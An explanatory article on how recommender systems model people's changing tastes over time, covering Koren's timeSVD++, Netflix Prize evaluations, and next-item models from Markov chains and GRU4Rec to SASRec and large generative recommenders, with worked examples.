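# Modelling how a person's tastes change in order to forecast their future choices

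## What a record of choices can show about changing tastes

Recommender systems are programs that select films, songs, products or news stories for a person by predicting what that person will like. Most of them learn from a choice record, the dated log of what someone rated, bought, played, clicked or asked for. Such a log can run for years, and people's tastes change in that time. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, gives the example of a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas within a year, and adds that a change in someone's family can drastically alter what they buy. Modelling changing tastes means estimating from the log what a person was disposed to like at each date it covers, and forecasting extends those estimates to dates after the log ends.

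### Choices, ratings, tastes and values

Suppose Ruth has used the same music streaming service for three years. On a Tuesday evening she plays an album of piano jazz. This is a choice, an event with a date. She gives the album four stars, and that rating is her own report of how much she liked it. Her taste for piano jazz is a disposition, something she would still have in a week when she listened to no music. Ruth also believes that an hour playing the piano is worth more than an hour of listening, and she would like her evenings to reflect that. This is a value, something that matters to her on reflection, and the service's log does not record it.

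The service has a complete record of Ruth's choices and ratings, but it has to infer her taste from them, and the inference can go wrong because choices have other causes. Every weekday morning Ruth plays the same dance playlist to get through her accounts. She doesn't much care for it, yet it is by far the most frequent entry in her log. The log may even change when nobody's taste has, because a housemate has started using the account.

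Ratings look closer to taste, but they are quite noisy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a film rating as the sum of the film's general appeal, the person's generosity with stars, the match between film and person, and noise from the occasion, such as mood or company. Only the match is taste in the sense that matters here. The data come from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. In 1,444 cases a member had rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86 but were identical only 49% of the time. Some of the differences may be real changes of taste and some are surely noise, but a single pair of ratings can't show which.

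The log also overrepresents things a person expected to like, because people rate what they watched and mostly watch what they expect to enjoy. MovieLens members went on to rate 10.2% of the unseen films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one star. The log therefore has the least data on things a person has so far avoided or ignored, so it gives little help in forecasting when they are about to start liking one of them.

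Values are even harder to infer from a record of choices. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that someone may reply to a post out of anger, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their mathematical model, a user has an impulsive part and a forward-looking part. When an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user moves on to the next item automatically; otherwise the forward-looking part decides whether to stay. Longer sessions would mean happier users if the impulsive part played no role, but when it does, sessions can lengthen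 while the user gets less out of them by the forward-looking part's standard. A platform that sees only behaviour has trouble telling these situations apart, even if it wants its users to be happy.

Asking people directly helps somewhat. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed with the stories they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their listed interests. The listed interests matched the full set of most-clicked categories much less well, with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. People's answers are also an imperfect measure of what they want, because the way of asking strongly influences the answer, according to *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018).

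### Estimating a taste from other people's choices

Ruth has heard a tiny fraction of the music on her service. Collaborative filtering fills the gaps by predicting one person's choices from patterns across many people's choices. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe two main ways to do it. Neighbourhood methods look for similar items or similar people: to predict someone's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, they might use that person's ratings of other war films, or other films with Tom Hanks. Matrix factorisation instead gives every person and every film a short list of learned numbers, often between 20 and 100 of them, called latent factors. A film's numbers describe its characteristics, a person's numbers describe how much that person likes each characteristic, and a good match between the two lists raises the predicted rating.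 The formula is

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

Here $\hat r_{ui}$ is the predicted rating of film $i$ by person $u$, and $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. The person's bias $b_u$ is how far that person tends to rate above or below the average, and the film's bias $b_i$ is how far the film tends to be rated above or below it. The last term multiplies each of the film's factors in $q_i$ by the person's matching factor in $p_u$ and adds up the results.

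Koren's standard example is predicting how a viewer named Joe will rate the film *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars. Joe is a critical viewer who rates 0.3 stars below average, and *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, so the prediction is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars. Any equally critical viewer would get the same prediction, because it doesn't yet account for taste. Two factors, romance and spectacle, can represent taste, using made-up values for illustration. If *Titanic* has 1.0 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle, and Joe has −0.6 and 0.4, the product is (1.0 × −0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.4, which lowers the prediction to 3.5 stars.

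The program learns these numbers by going through the known ratings one at a time, computing its error on each, and adjusting the factors to make that error smaller. A penalty on large values keeps it from assigning someone an extreme taste based on only a few ratings. Nobody names the factors in advance, but some have a recognizable meaning. In the Netflix data that Koren and colleagues used, one factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end, and serious dramas with strong female leads at the other.

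The formula contains no date, so a single $p_u$ covers the whole period. If Ruth listened to folk in her first year and jazz in her third, her $p_u$ would fall somewhere between the two and would not describe her tastes in either year. One remedy is to let the biases and the person's factors vary with time, as Koren's timeSVD++ does.

Even with dated ratings, a model can learn only what the ratings have already revealed about how well a film matches a person's taste. Chen and colleagues asked MovieLens members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and 551 of these guesses were followed by an actual rating at least a day later. The guesses correlated 0.69 with the later ratings, against 0.54 for matrix factorisation, even though the model had each member's latest ratings. But for 238 guesses about films that members had in fact rated before, mostly older and widely rated titles,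 matrix factorisation did slightly better than the members, at 0.70 against 0.67. The study did not examine changing tastes, but people's knowledge of their own taste seems to help most where there is little data, as there is when a taste is just forming.

### How the Netflix Prize made dates matter

Koren wrote in 2009 that, with very few exceptions, research on recommender systems had not dealt with how people's behaviour changes over time. A Netflix contest drew attention to the subject. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by some 480,000 customers. It offered a million dollars to the first entrant to predict a set of withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of a prediction error with large errors weighted more. Cinematch's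 RMSE was 0.9525 stars, so the winner had to lower it to 0.8572.

According to Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, Netflix supplied the date of every rating because it cared more about predicting future ratings than about explaining past ones, although Cinematch itself did not use dates. For the same reason, the contest's test ratings came from the most recent part of the data. The organisers set aside the last nine films each customer had rated, or fewer for customers with short histories (Koren, 2009, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*). Contestants therefore had to predict each person's later ratings largely from earlier ones, which gave an edge to models that handled time well.

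The entry that won the 2008 progress prize modelled time in more depth than its predecessor. By April 2009, the blog post *Temporal Collaborative Filtering* (2009) described researchers using timestamps to get closer to winning the million dollars. Its author doubted that anyone would deploy that part of the algorithms after the prize was won. In July 2009 the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which included Koren, finished with an RMSE of 0.8567. A rival team matched that score to four decimal places but submitted twenty minutes later. The blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) reported that Koren's paper on temporal dynamics won the best paper award that summer at KDD, a data-mining conference.

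Predicting each film's average rating for everybody already gives an RMSE of about 1.05, and Feuerverger and colleagues thought the contest's winning score was close to the best attainable, given how inconsistently people rate. All improvements combined, including any from foreseeing changes of taste, could therefore lower the error by only about a fifth of a star.

### Three different things to forecast

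Netflix Prize contestants received a person, a film and the date the person rated it, and had to predict how many stars the person gave. In a separate contest on the same data, described on RecSysWiki's *KDD Cup 2007* page, entrants had to predict which customers would rate which films during 2006. These tasks differ because a person can be very likely to watch a film and quite unlikely to love it. People who talk about predicting what someone "will like" often confuse at least three targets.

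Ruth plays the dance playlist at nine every weekday morning, so a model can correctly predict her next choice at that hour without having learned anything about her taste. What she plays next also depends on what the service puts on her screen. The forecast is easy to check because she presses play within minutes.

Forecasting taste some months ahead means, for example, predicting in July how much Ruth will like piano jazz in October. A single play can't show whether the prediction was right. An evaluator needs a series of later choices or ratings, and has to separate her taste from the noise and selection effects described above. The Netflix Prize came fairly close to testing this kind of forecast, although its rules did not require a gap of months between the last known rating and the ones to predict.

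If Ruth has a child or loses much of her hearing, her values may change, and she may want different things from music and from her evenings generally. Her log up to that point contains no examples of her living that way. The later log will still record only her choices, so even an evaluator who waited for it would have to talk to her to find out whether a forecast about her values was right.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. A service could predict Ruth's next track almost perfectly and still fail to predict what she will care about in two years.

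### Persistence, extrapolation and anticipation

Excluding the work playlist, piano jazz made up 10% of the music Ruth picked for pleasure in January, 20% in April and 30% in July. It is now the end of July, and the service is trying to forecast the share for October.

A persistence forecast gives 30% because it assumes that Ruth's future taste will equal the latest estimate of her present taste. A trend extrapolation gives 40% because it assumes that her taste will keep changing as it has been. If the October figure turns out to be 40%, the extrapolation was right and more useful than persistence, but it only continued a change that Ruth's plays had shown since the spring.

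Suppose that Ruth joins a choir in September. By October, half of what she plays for pleasure is choral music, and piano jazz has fallen to 10%. September is a turning point, after which her taste moves in a direction that its earlier trend did not indicate. The persistence forecast for jazz misses by 20 percentage points, and the more ambitious extrapolation misses by 30.

Anticipation means correctly predicting a change of taste before the person's own choices show it. Here, it would have meant forecasting in July, when Ruth had never played any choral music, that she would turn to it. Other listeners with a history like hers might often have moved on to choral music, a pattern that collaborative filtering could pick up. The evidence might also lie outside the log, such as a choir audition in her calendar. A service that detects her first choral plays in September and adjusts within a day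 is useful, but it is making a new persistence forecast from a more recent estimate of her tastes.

The central question about models of changing taste is whether they ever anticipate in this sense, or whether they do well by keeping their estimates up to date and continuing trends that are already visible. Average error can't settle this, because if only a few listeners in a hundred reach a turning point in a given season, a model can miss all of them and still score well overall. Koren did not claim to anticipate such changes. He called estimating future changes in a user's preferences "seemingly too difficult" with the limited data available for each person.

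The same question arises for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from evidence about them and acts on the result. Much of its evidence is again a record of choices, such as the requests someone makes and the suggestions they accept or turn down. Its conclusions are also hard to check. *MTRec* (2025) describes a recommender that infers a hidden "mental reward" from people's actions. Its developers had no true rewards to compare with, so they checked whether the inferred ones behaved plausibly, for instance by falling as a session went on and the user presumably got tired. This kind of check can't establish what a person wants now, let alone what they will want after a turning point. Mistakes also do more harm when the system acts. If Ruth's music service is out of date in October, she can skip a song, but an assistant working from the July estimate might buy her a season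 of jazz concerts on the nights the choir rehearses.

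## timeSVD++: a factor model in which people and items change over time

Koren's timeSVD++ keeps the structure of the matrix factorisation formula but lets three parts vary with the date: a film's bias, a person's bias and a person's tastes. SVD stands for singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into factors. The plus signs refer to an extra term based on which films a person has rated, regardless of how many stars they gave.

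Koren developed the model on the Netflix Prize data, which run from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. He reports that the average customer rated 208 films over 40 different days. This is little data for tracing changes in a person's taste, which explains much of the model's design.

### Biases that change with the date

For films, Koren divided the six years into 30 bins of about ten weeks. Each film has a constant bias plus a correction for each bin:

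$$b_i(t) = b_i + b_{i,\mathrm{Bin}(t)}$$

If an actor's new hit leads people to rate one of the actor's old films higher, the old film gets a positive correction for those weeks. The corrections also capture changes that affect all films at once, such as a jump in Netflix ratings in early 2004. Shorter bins would follow changes more closely but contain fewer ratings. Koren found that a wide range of bin widths worked about equally well.

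Bins don't suit individual people. The average film had about 5,600 ratings, or nearly 190 per bin, but the average person would have had about seven. Koren therefore described a person's bias with a constant, a slope and a one-day term:

$$b_u(t) = b_u + \alpha_u \cdot \mathrm{dev}_u(t) + b_{u,t}$$

The slope $\alpha_u$ is a single number representing gradual drift in how generously the person rates. The one-day term $b_{u,t}$ has a separate value for each day on which the person rated anything. Koren added it because the ratings someone gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value. The person may be in a good mood or judging the films against each other, or a different member of the household may be rating.

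The slope multiplies a measure of how far the date lies from the middle of the person's ratings:

$$\mathrm{dev}_u(t) = \mathrm{sign}(t-\bar t_u)\cdot|t-\bar t_u|^{0.4}$$

Here $\bar t_u$ is the mean date of the person's ratings, and the sign is negative before that date and positive after it. Koren chose the power 0.4 because it predicted held-out ratings best. The deviation is 4 for a rating 32 days after the mean date and 16 for a rating 1,024 days after it. With a slope of 0.02, these deviations would put the person's ratings 0.08 and 0.32 stars above their constant level.

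This curve is steepest at the mean date and flattens on either side. The deviation rises from 0 to 9 in the first 243 days after the mean date, but by only 7 more in the next 781. The mean date just reflects when someone happened to use the service, so there is no psychological reason for their generosity to change fastest then. If Joe, the critical viewer of *Titanic*, rates fifty films next month, his mean date moves later, and so does the supposed period of fastest change.

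Extending the curve beyond the last rating predicts further change in the same direction at an ever slower rate, which is a cautious kind of trend extrapolation. The curve can't reverse, so it can't represent a turning point, even one that has already happened.

Koren also tried a more flexible curve, a spline. It places a few control points across each person's rating dates (about four for someone with 208 ratings) and averages the values at those points, weighting the nearest ones most heavily. The curve can rise and fall within the period the log covers, but after the last control point the relative weights stop changing, so the curve is flat. The spline therefore gives a persistence forecast of the person's bias.

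### Tastes that change with the date

Koren gave each of a person's latent factors the same three parts. For factor number $k$,

$$p_{uk}(t) = p_{uk} + \alpha_{uk} \cdot \mathrm{dev}_u(t) + p_{uk,t}$$

If factor $k$ measured romance, $p_{uk}$ would be the person's lasting taste for romance, $\alpha_{uk}$ its drift, and $p_{uk,t}$ how far it departs from the usual on a single day. Koren considered changes in taste the hardest to capture, because each is spread over many factors. With 200 factors and 40 rating days, the model estimates 8,000 one-day values and 400 constants and slopes for an average customer, all from 208 ratings. This is workable only because a penalty on large values keeps most of the numbers close to zero.

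The films' own factors, $q_i$, stay fixed because Koren regarded items, unlike people, as static. *Recurrent Recommender Networks* (Wu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives a counterexample: *Plan 9 from Outer Space* went from a truly awful film to one that people love for its awfulness. In timeSVD++ the film's bias can rise as its reputation changes, but this raises the predicted rating for everybody, including people with no interest in bad films.

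The last ingredient is implicit feedback. The films someone bothers to rate reveal something about their taste, even without the stars. Each film $j$ therefore has a second list of factors, $y_j$, which shifts the estimated taste of anyone who rated it. The full prediction rule is

$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i^{\top}\Big(p_u(t) + |R(u)|^{-1/2}\sum_{j \in R(u)} y_j\Big)$$

where $R(u)$ is the set of films the person has rated. Dividing by the square root of their number keeps the sum on a similar scale for light and heavy raters. The sum ignores dates, so a film rated in 2000 counts as much as one rated in 2005. For the contest, Koren also included the films whose ratings he had to predict, since Netflix had disclosed which films those were. Strictly, this is information about people's later choices that a real forecaster would not have.

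Joe's rating of *Titanic* shows how the pieces fit together. The static formula predicted 3.5 stars. Suppose that he now rates the film 1,024 days after his mean date, so that his deviation is 16, and take some made-up values for the new terms:

- *Titanic* is slightly out of fashion, with a correction of −0.1 for that bin. Its bias falls from 0.5 to 0.4.
- Joe has become more generous, with a slope of 0.02. His bias rises from −0.3 to 0.02.
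- His taste for romance has a slope of 0.025, so it rises from −0.6 to −0.2. His taste for spectacle is still 0.4, and the match with the film is now (1.0 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.

Without the one-day terms and the implicit feedback, the prediction is 3.7 + 0.4 + 0.02 + 0 = 4.12 stars. Joe's predicted rating has risen by 0.62, but his taste accounts for only 0.4 of that. His generosity adds 0.32, and the film's dip in popularity subtracts 0.1.

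### Fitting the model

Koren fitted timeSVD++ by gradient descent, the same rating-by-rating correction of errors that trains plain matrix factorisation. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, give the steps for the static model. For a person's bias and factors they are

$$b_u \leftarrow b_u + \gamma\,(e - \lambda b_u), \qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e\, q_i - \lambda p_u)$$

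Here $e$ is the actual rating minus the predicted one, the learning rate $\gamma$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty that pulls each number towards zero. The steps for the date-dependent terms are analogous. For a slope, the program multiplies the error by the deviation. The fit converges after about 30 passes through the data and takes about twice as long as it would without dates.

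One-day terms let the fit separate a mood from a lasting change. Suppose a customer has rated twenty films, five of them on one cheerful evening when she gave each film a star more than she normally would. Without one-day terms, her constant bias would rise by about a quarter of a star, and all later predictions of her ratings would be too high by that much. With them, that evening's term can account for most of the extra star. If she stayed generous for months, every new rating would push up her constant bias or her slope, while each one-day term would be affected only by that day's ratings.

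The penalties also affect how much drift the model fits. In the baseline predictor for the winning entry, Koren set $\lambda$ to 0.03 for a person's constant bias and to 50 for the slope. These values can't be compared directly, because the slope multiplies deviations that can exceed 10. But for someone whose ratings typically lie about 130 days from their mean date, and considering each term on its own, the penalty halves the best-fitting slope and shrinks the constant by only 3%. The fitted trends are therefore quite shallow, and predictions made with them stay closer to persistence than they would without the penalty.

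### How much the dates helped

Koren first tested the biases alone, without any factors for taste. All of the scores below are RMSEs on about 1.4 million withheld ratings.

| Date-dependent terms in the baseline | RMSE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9799 |
| Film bins | 0.9771 |
| Film bins, linear drift in the person's bias | 0.9731 |
| Film bins, spline for the person's bias | 0.9714 |
| Film bins, linear drift, one-day terms | 0.9605 |
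| Film bins, spline, one-day terms | 0.9603 |

Going from no dates to film bins, linear drift and one-day terms lowers the error by 0.0194. About two thirds of that gain, 0.0126, comes from effects that last a single day. Once the model includes these, it hardly matters whether the person's bias follows a linear drift or a spline. The two make different forecasts, a slowing trend and a flat line, so on this test extrapolating a person's generosity did no better than assuming that it would stay the same. (The comparison isn't a pure test of forecasting, because the curves also fit the past differently.)

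Two further refinements had more to do with how people use the rating scale than with what they like. Letting each person's response to a film's general popularity vary from day to day brought the error down to 0.9555, close to the 0.9514 that Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored on the same ratings, even though this baseline doesn't model individual taste. Koren then let each film's bias depend on how many films the person had rated that day, which lowered the error to 0.9278. He thought this helped because people who rate in bulk, long after watching, tend to pick out films they remember as very good or very bad. He didn't think their tastes had changed much, and most of the benefit disappeared in models that included taste. He also looked for seasonal and day-of-the-week patterns and found none that helped much.

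The complete models compare as follows, with SVD standing for matrix factorisation with biases and SVD++ for the same model with implicit feedback.

| Number of factors | SVD | SVD++ | timeSVD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9140 | 0.9131 | 0.8971 |
| 20 | 0.9074 | 0.9032 | 0.8891 |
| 50 | 0.9046 | 0.8952 | 0.8824 |
| 100 | 0.9025 | 0.8924 | 0.8805 |
| 200 | 0.9009 | 0.8911 | 0.8799 |

At 200 factors, using dates lowers the error by 0.0112. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) point out in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that contestants considered 0.01 a large difference. The leading score fell by about that much in the year between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes.

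As Koren emphasised, timeSVD++ with 10 factors beats SVD with 200, but the number of factors is a misleading measure of the models' size. With one-day terms for 40 days, the 10-factor timeSVD++ uses about 420 numbers to describe an average customer's tastes, twice as many as the 200-factor SVD.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.0112 comes from tracking tastes, because timeSVD++ includes the date-dependent biases as well. Koren sometimes left out the one-day taste terms to save memory. That version scored 0.8814 with 200 factors, only 0.0015 worse than the full model. The comparison is rough because the bias terms also differed slightly, but one-day changes of taste seem to contribute little.

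### Why discounting old ratings made predictions worse

Koren found that giving old ratings less weight, an obvious way to handle changing tastes, made predictions worse. He tried many rates of decay, in factor models and in neighbourhood models. With a half-life of one year, for example, a rating from three years ago would count one eighth as much as a rating from today. Predictions consistently improved as he made the decay slower.

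Koren found that, with so few ratings per person, discounting old ones did more harm than good, but he did not conclude that tastes are stable. He explained that many old preferences persist and that an old rating carries information about the item as well as the person. Suppose that Ruth gave high ratings to two folk albums in her first year and has since lost interest in folk. Those ratings are now a poor guide to what she will want to hear, but they are still evidence that the two albums appeal to the same people, which helps the service make predictions for other listeners.

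His neighbourhood model uses dates differently. It multiplies the influence of each related film the person has rated by $e^{-\beta_u \Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between that rating and the one to be predicted, and $\beta_u$ is a decay rate learned for that person. Two high ratings in the same week are then stronger evidence that the films are related than two high ratings five years apart. But old ratings still count as much as recent ones when the program learns how the films are related. This lowered the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. So reducing the influence of old ratings on predictions of a person's present taste did help, as long as the program still learned from all of them.

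The result may depend on how scarce the data are. A music service with tens of thousands of plays per listener could lose more of them without much harm to its predictions.

### A model of the past, used on the future

One of Koren's stated principles for his models is that "we do not try to extrapolate future temporal dynamics". He aimed to describe the past accurately enough to tell lasting preferences from passing noise, and then to rely on the lasting preferences.

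The model can't learn a one-day term for a day that hasn't happened yet, though these terms were responsible for most of the gain in the baselines. Koren and Bell set the term to zero on such days. They describe the one-day terms as a kind of data cleaning, which improves predictions by removing the effect of unusual days from the estimates of everything else. For example, the term for the customer's cheerful evening is useless for predicting next month, but because of it the estimate of her constant bias is about right.

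The explanation is plausible, but it may not account for the whole gain, because the model could have learned one-day terms for some of the test dates. Netflix randomly divided each customer's last nine ratings into three groups and published the star ratings for one group, which Koren added to his training data. If someone rated all nine films in one evening, about three of those ratings would help fit that evening's term, which would then improve the predictions for the other six. The random split also means that a person's test ratings did not always come after all their training ratings, although Koren describes them that way.

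Koren and Bell mention that many test ratings fall on dates with no other rating by the same person, but they give no count. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, report that people most often gave one or two ratings in a day. Since the average was about five, a minority of busy days must account for a large share of all ratings. For a test rating from one of those days, the training data could easily have included others the same person gave that day. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from cleaning and how much from same-day hints.

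The slopes, by contrast, do extend into the future. To predict a rating later than everything else in a person's log, timeSVD++ evaluates the drift curve at the new date, and Koren and Bell acknowledge that their predictions often involve extrapolation in time. The result is a persistence forecast with a small, slowing trend added.

timeSVD++ cannot anticipate a change that a person's own ratings haven't begun to show, such as Ruth's turn to choral music. It learns each person's slopes from their own ratings, and the penalty pulls those slopes towards zero rather than towards the slopes of similar people. Other people's ratings help to determine what the factors mean and where each film lies on them, but not how Ruth's tastes will change.

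### Later baselines and stricter tests

A new model can look good merely because its inventor compared it with a badly tuned rival. Rendle and colleagues investigated this problem and, for the Netflix data, traced how contestants gradually improved plain matrix factorisation, from early errors of 0.93 or 0.94 on the validation ratings to errors of 0.8998 and 0.8985 on the test ratings. The best of these is only 0.0024 better than the SVD in Koren's table, so he compared timeSVD++ with a fair baseline. His most accurate variant of timeSVD++, with 2,000 factors and terms for the number of ratings per day, reached an error of 0.8762.

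timeSVD++ is less certain to suit other data. Lo, Liao and Chang (2015), in *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences*, object that it needs a lot of tuning and may be too specific to one dataset. They instead learn a rule for how each person's factors move from one period to the next. Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018), in *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts Using A Component-Based Factorised Latent Approach*, built a model in which they could switch components of preference on and off, and found that which components drifted depended heavily on the dataset and domain. One-day effects may therefore dominate only when people rate films on Netflix.

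Rendle and colleagues also re-ran several older models on ten million MovieLens ratings. Other researchers had reported errors of 0.8256 and 0.803 for plain matrix factorisation, but Rendle and colleagues got 0.7720 by tuning it carefully. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of factors, reached 0.7633. Adding dates to the Bayesian version again helped, lowering the error to 0.7587, but adding implicit feedback instead helped more, lowering it to 0.7563. Adding both gave 0.7523.

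However, this is not evidence about forecasting, because the MovieLens test ratings were a random tenth of the data. To predict a rating, the model could often use ratings that the same person gave later. Rendle and colleagues call this interpolation, but class the Netflix test as forecasting.

Wu and colleagues argue that even the Netflix test is closer to interpolation than to forecasting. A customer who left in 2003 has test ratings from 2003, but the training data include other people's ratings from that year and the next two. A model can therefore learn how well a film was being rated in the weeks it has to predict. To remove this advantage, they trained models on ratings up to November 2005 and tested them on ratings from December 2005. On this split, timeSVD++ lost its lead over static matrix factorisation, with an error of 0.9275 against 0.9252. When they used only the last six months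 of training data, the errors were 0.9589 and 0.9584. On ratings from the film site IMDb, which covered 15 years, timeSVD++ had a much lower error, 2.0037 against 2.3913.

Wu and colleagues were proposing a competing model, and they ran timeSVD++ themselves with someone else's implementation. The MovieLens results show that such runs can be off by 0.05 or more, so a deficit of 0.0023 is weak evidence that using dates made the forecasts worse. But the Netflix Prize scores can't show that using dates improved real forecasts either, because the contestants never had to predict ratings for a month in which they had no ratings from anyone.

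## Next-item models: predicting the following choice from the order of past ones

timeSVD++ predicts how many stars a person will give a film that someone else has already picked out. A music service or a shop has few star ratings to learn from, and it has to do the picking itself, from a catalogue that may hold millions of items. Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*, call a different task the industry standard of almost a decade: predicting the next item. A next-item model reads a person's choices in order and gives every item in the catalogue a score for coming next. It needs no ratings, because each choice in the log is the right answer to a question about the choices before it. A log of 500 plays contains 499 such questions.

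Researchers often measure the accuracy of next-item models by hit rate instead of RMSE. The hit rate is how often the item a person chose next is among the model's top ten predictions.

### From transition tables to recurrent networks

The simplest next-item model is a first-order Markov chain, a table of how often each item follows each other item. Suppose a service has only three albums and counts what its listeners played after each one.

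| Just played | Folk next | Jazz next | Choral next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Jazz | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Choral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Ruth has just played the jazz album, so the chain gives a 30% chance that she will play the choral one next. She has never played choral music, so the 30% comes entirely from other listeners' plays. This lets the chain anticipate her choice in a way that timeSVD++ cannot. But it gives the same 30% for everyone who has just played the jazz album, whether or not they are about to join a choir.

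The probability of a given choice two plays ahead is the sum of the probabilities of every route to it. The chance that Ruth's second play from now is choral is (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38. Many plays ahead, the probabilities settle at 22.5% folk, 35% jazz and 42.5% choral wherever she started, so the long-range forecast is the same for everybody. The same arithmetic works for genres instead of albums.

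A first-order chain uses only the latest item. Using the latest two requires a row for every pair, and with a catalogue of six million songs that makes 36 trillion rows, nearly all of them empty. Quadrana, Reznakova and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Musical Taste Evolution with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give this as a reason for using a recurrent network, which replaces the table with a running summary of the whole history. GRU4Rec, introduced by Hidasi and colleagues in 2015, stores the summary as a list of numbers $h$ and revises it after every item:

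$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

$\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new summary that the network computes from the latest item and the old summary. The update gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old summary the proposal replaces. If one number in the old summary is 0.8 and its proposed replacement is −0.2, a gate of 0.1 gives 0.70 and a gate of 0.9 gives −0.10. A second gate controls how much of the old summary goes into the proposal. The network then turns the updated summary into a score for each item.

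All listeners share the same network, so Ruth has no latent factors of her own. The model represents her taste only by the summary it computes from her log. In principle, the network could learn from thousands of other people which first plays usually mark a lasting change in taste. Its gate could then let those plays change the summary a lot, while the network treats others as one-offs.

Quadrana and colleagues tested a network of this kind at Pandora, an American internet radio company. Their log covered a year in which about 330,000 listeners added some three million personal stations, each starting from an artist, track, composer or genre. They kept only stations that people had found through the search box, to reduce the influence of Pandora's own suggestions, which makes this log a better guide to taste than a list of plays. They trained the network on eleven months and tested it on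 the twelfth. Its top ten suggestions contained only 4.8% of the stations listeners then added. A much simpler method, which looks up the stations that most often share a listener with the latest one, found 4.5%. Longer histories did help the network, which did about 12% better than the lookup for people with more than five earlier stations but worse for people with fewer.

### Attention and masked training

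SASRec, which Kang and McAuley introduced in 2018, drops the running summary and compares items in the history directly, a method called self-attention. Each choice starts as a list of numbers for the item plus another list for its position in the sequence. Three learned matrices turn these into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at step $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l \le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

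where $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. The weight $a_{tj}$ is the share that choice $j$ gets in the blend, and the weights add up to one. Say that Ruth played a folk album, then her dance playlist, then a jazz album, and that the latest query gives scaled products of 1, 0 and 2 with the three keys. The weights are then 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The jazz album dominates, and the playlist hardly counts although it is more recent than the folk.

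Koren's discounting lowered the influence of every old rating, while attention weights depend on both the item and its position in the sequence, so an album from three years ago can outweigh one from last night. A high weight means only that the item helps to predict the next choice, and the person may no longer like it.

SASRec predicts the next item at every step, using only the choices up to that point. BERT4Rec, from Sun and colleagues in 2019, hides some items at random and learns to fill them in from the choices on both sides. To make a forecast, it fills in a blank added to the end of the history, but most of its training is interpolation. If Ruth played choral music in September and again in November, a blank in October is easy to fill, but filling it teaches the model little about predicting the September choice from earlier ones.

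### The large generative recommenders

All of these models are small by current standards. Khrylchenko and colleagues say that such systems usually use a history of 100 to 256 past interactions and have at most a few million parameters, not counting the lists of numbers that represent items.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) at Meta introduced HSTU, which was much larger than earlier next-item models. They train it on people's actions on a platform much as others train language models on text, which is why such systems are called generative recommenders. The ranking version takes alternating items and responses as input (a video, watched to the end; another video, skipped) and predicts the response to the next item. It handles histories of up to 8,192 entries. The full system has 1.5 trillion parameters, nearly all of them representing items and other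 features. Its accuracy kept improving as a power law of computing power over a thousandfold increase in that power.

HSTU also changes the attention formula so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. Ten jazz albums therefore affect the result more than one does, whereas ordinary attention would average the ten together. Zhai and colleagues wanted the model to capture how strongly a person prefers something as well as what they prefer.

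OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, merges the two usual stages, finding candidates and ranking them, into a single network, according to *Catalog-Native LLM* (2025). Generative retrieval systems often represent each item as a short series of codes derived from its content, and recommend an item by predicting its codes one at a time. A new video shares codes with similar older ones, so the model has some information about it before anyone has watched it.

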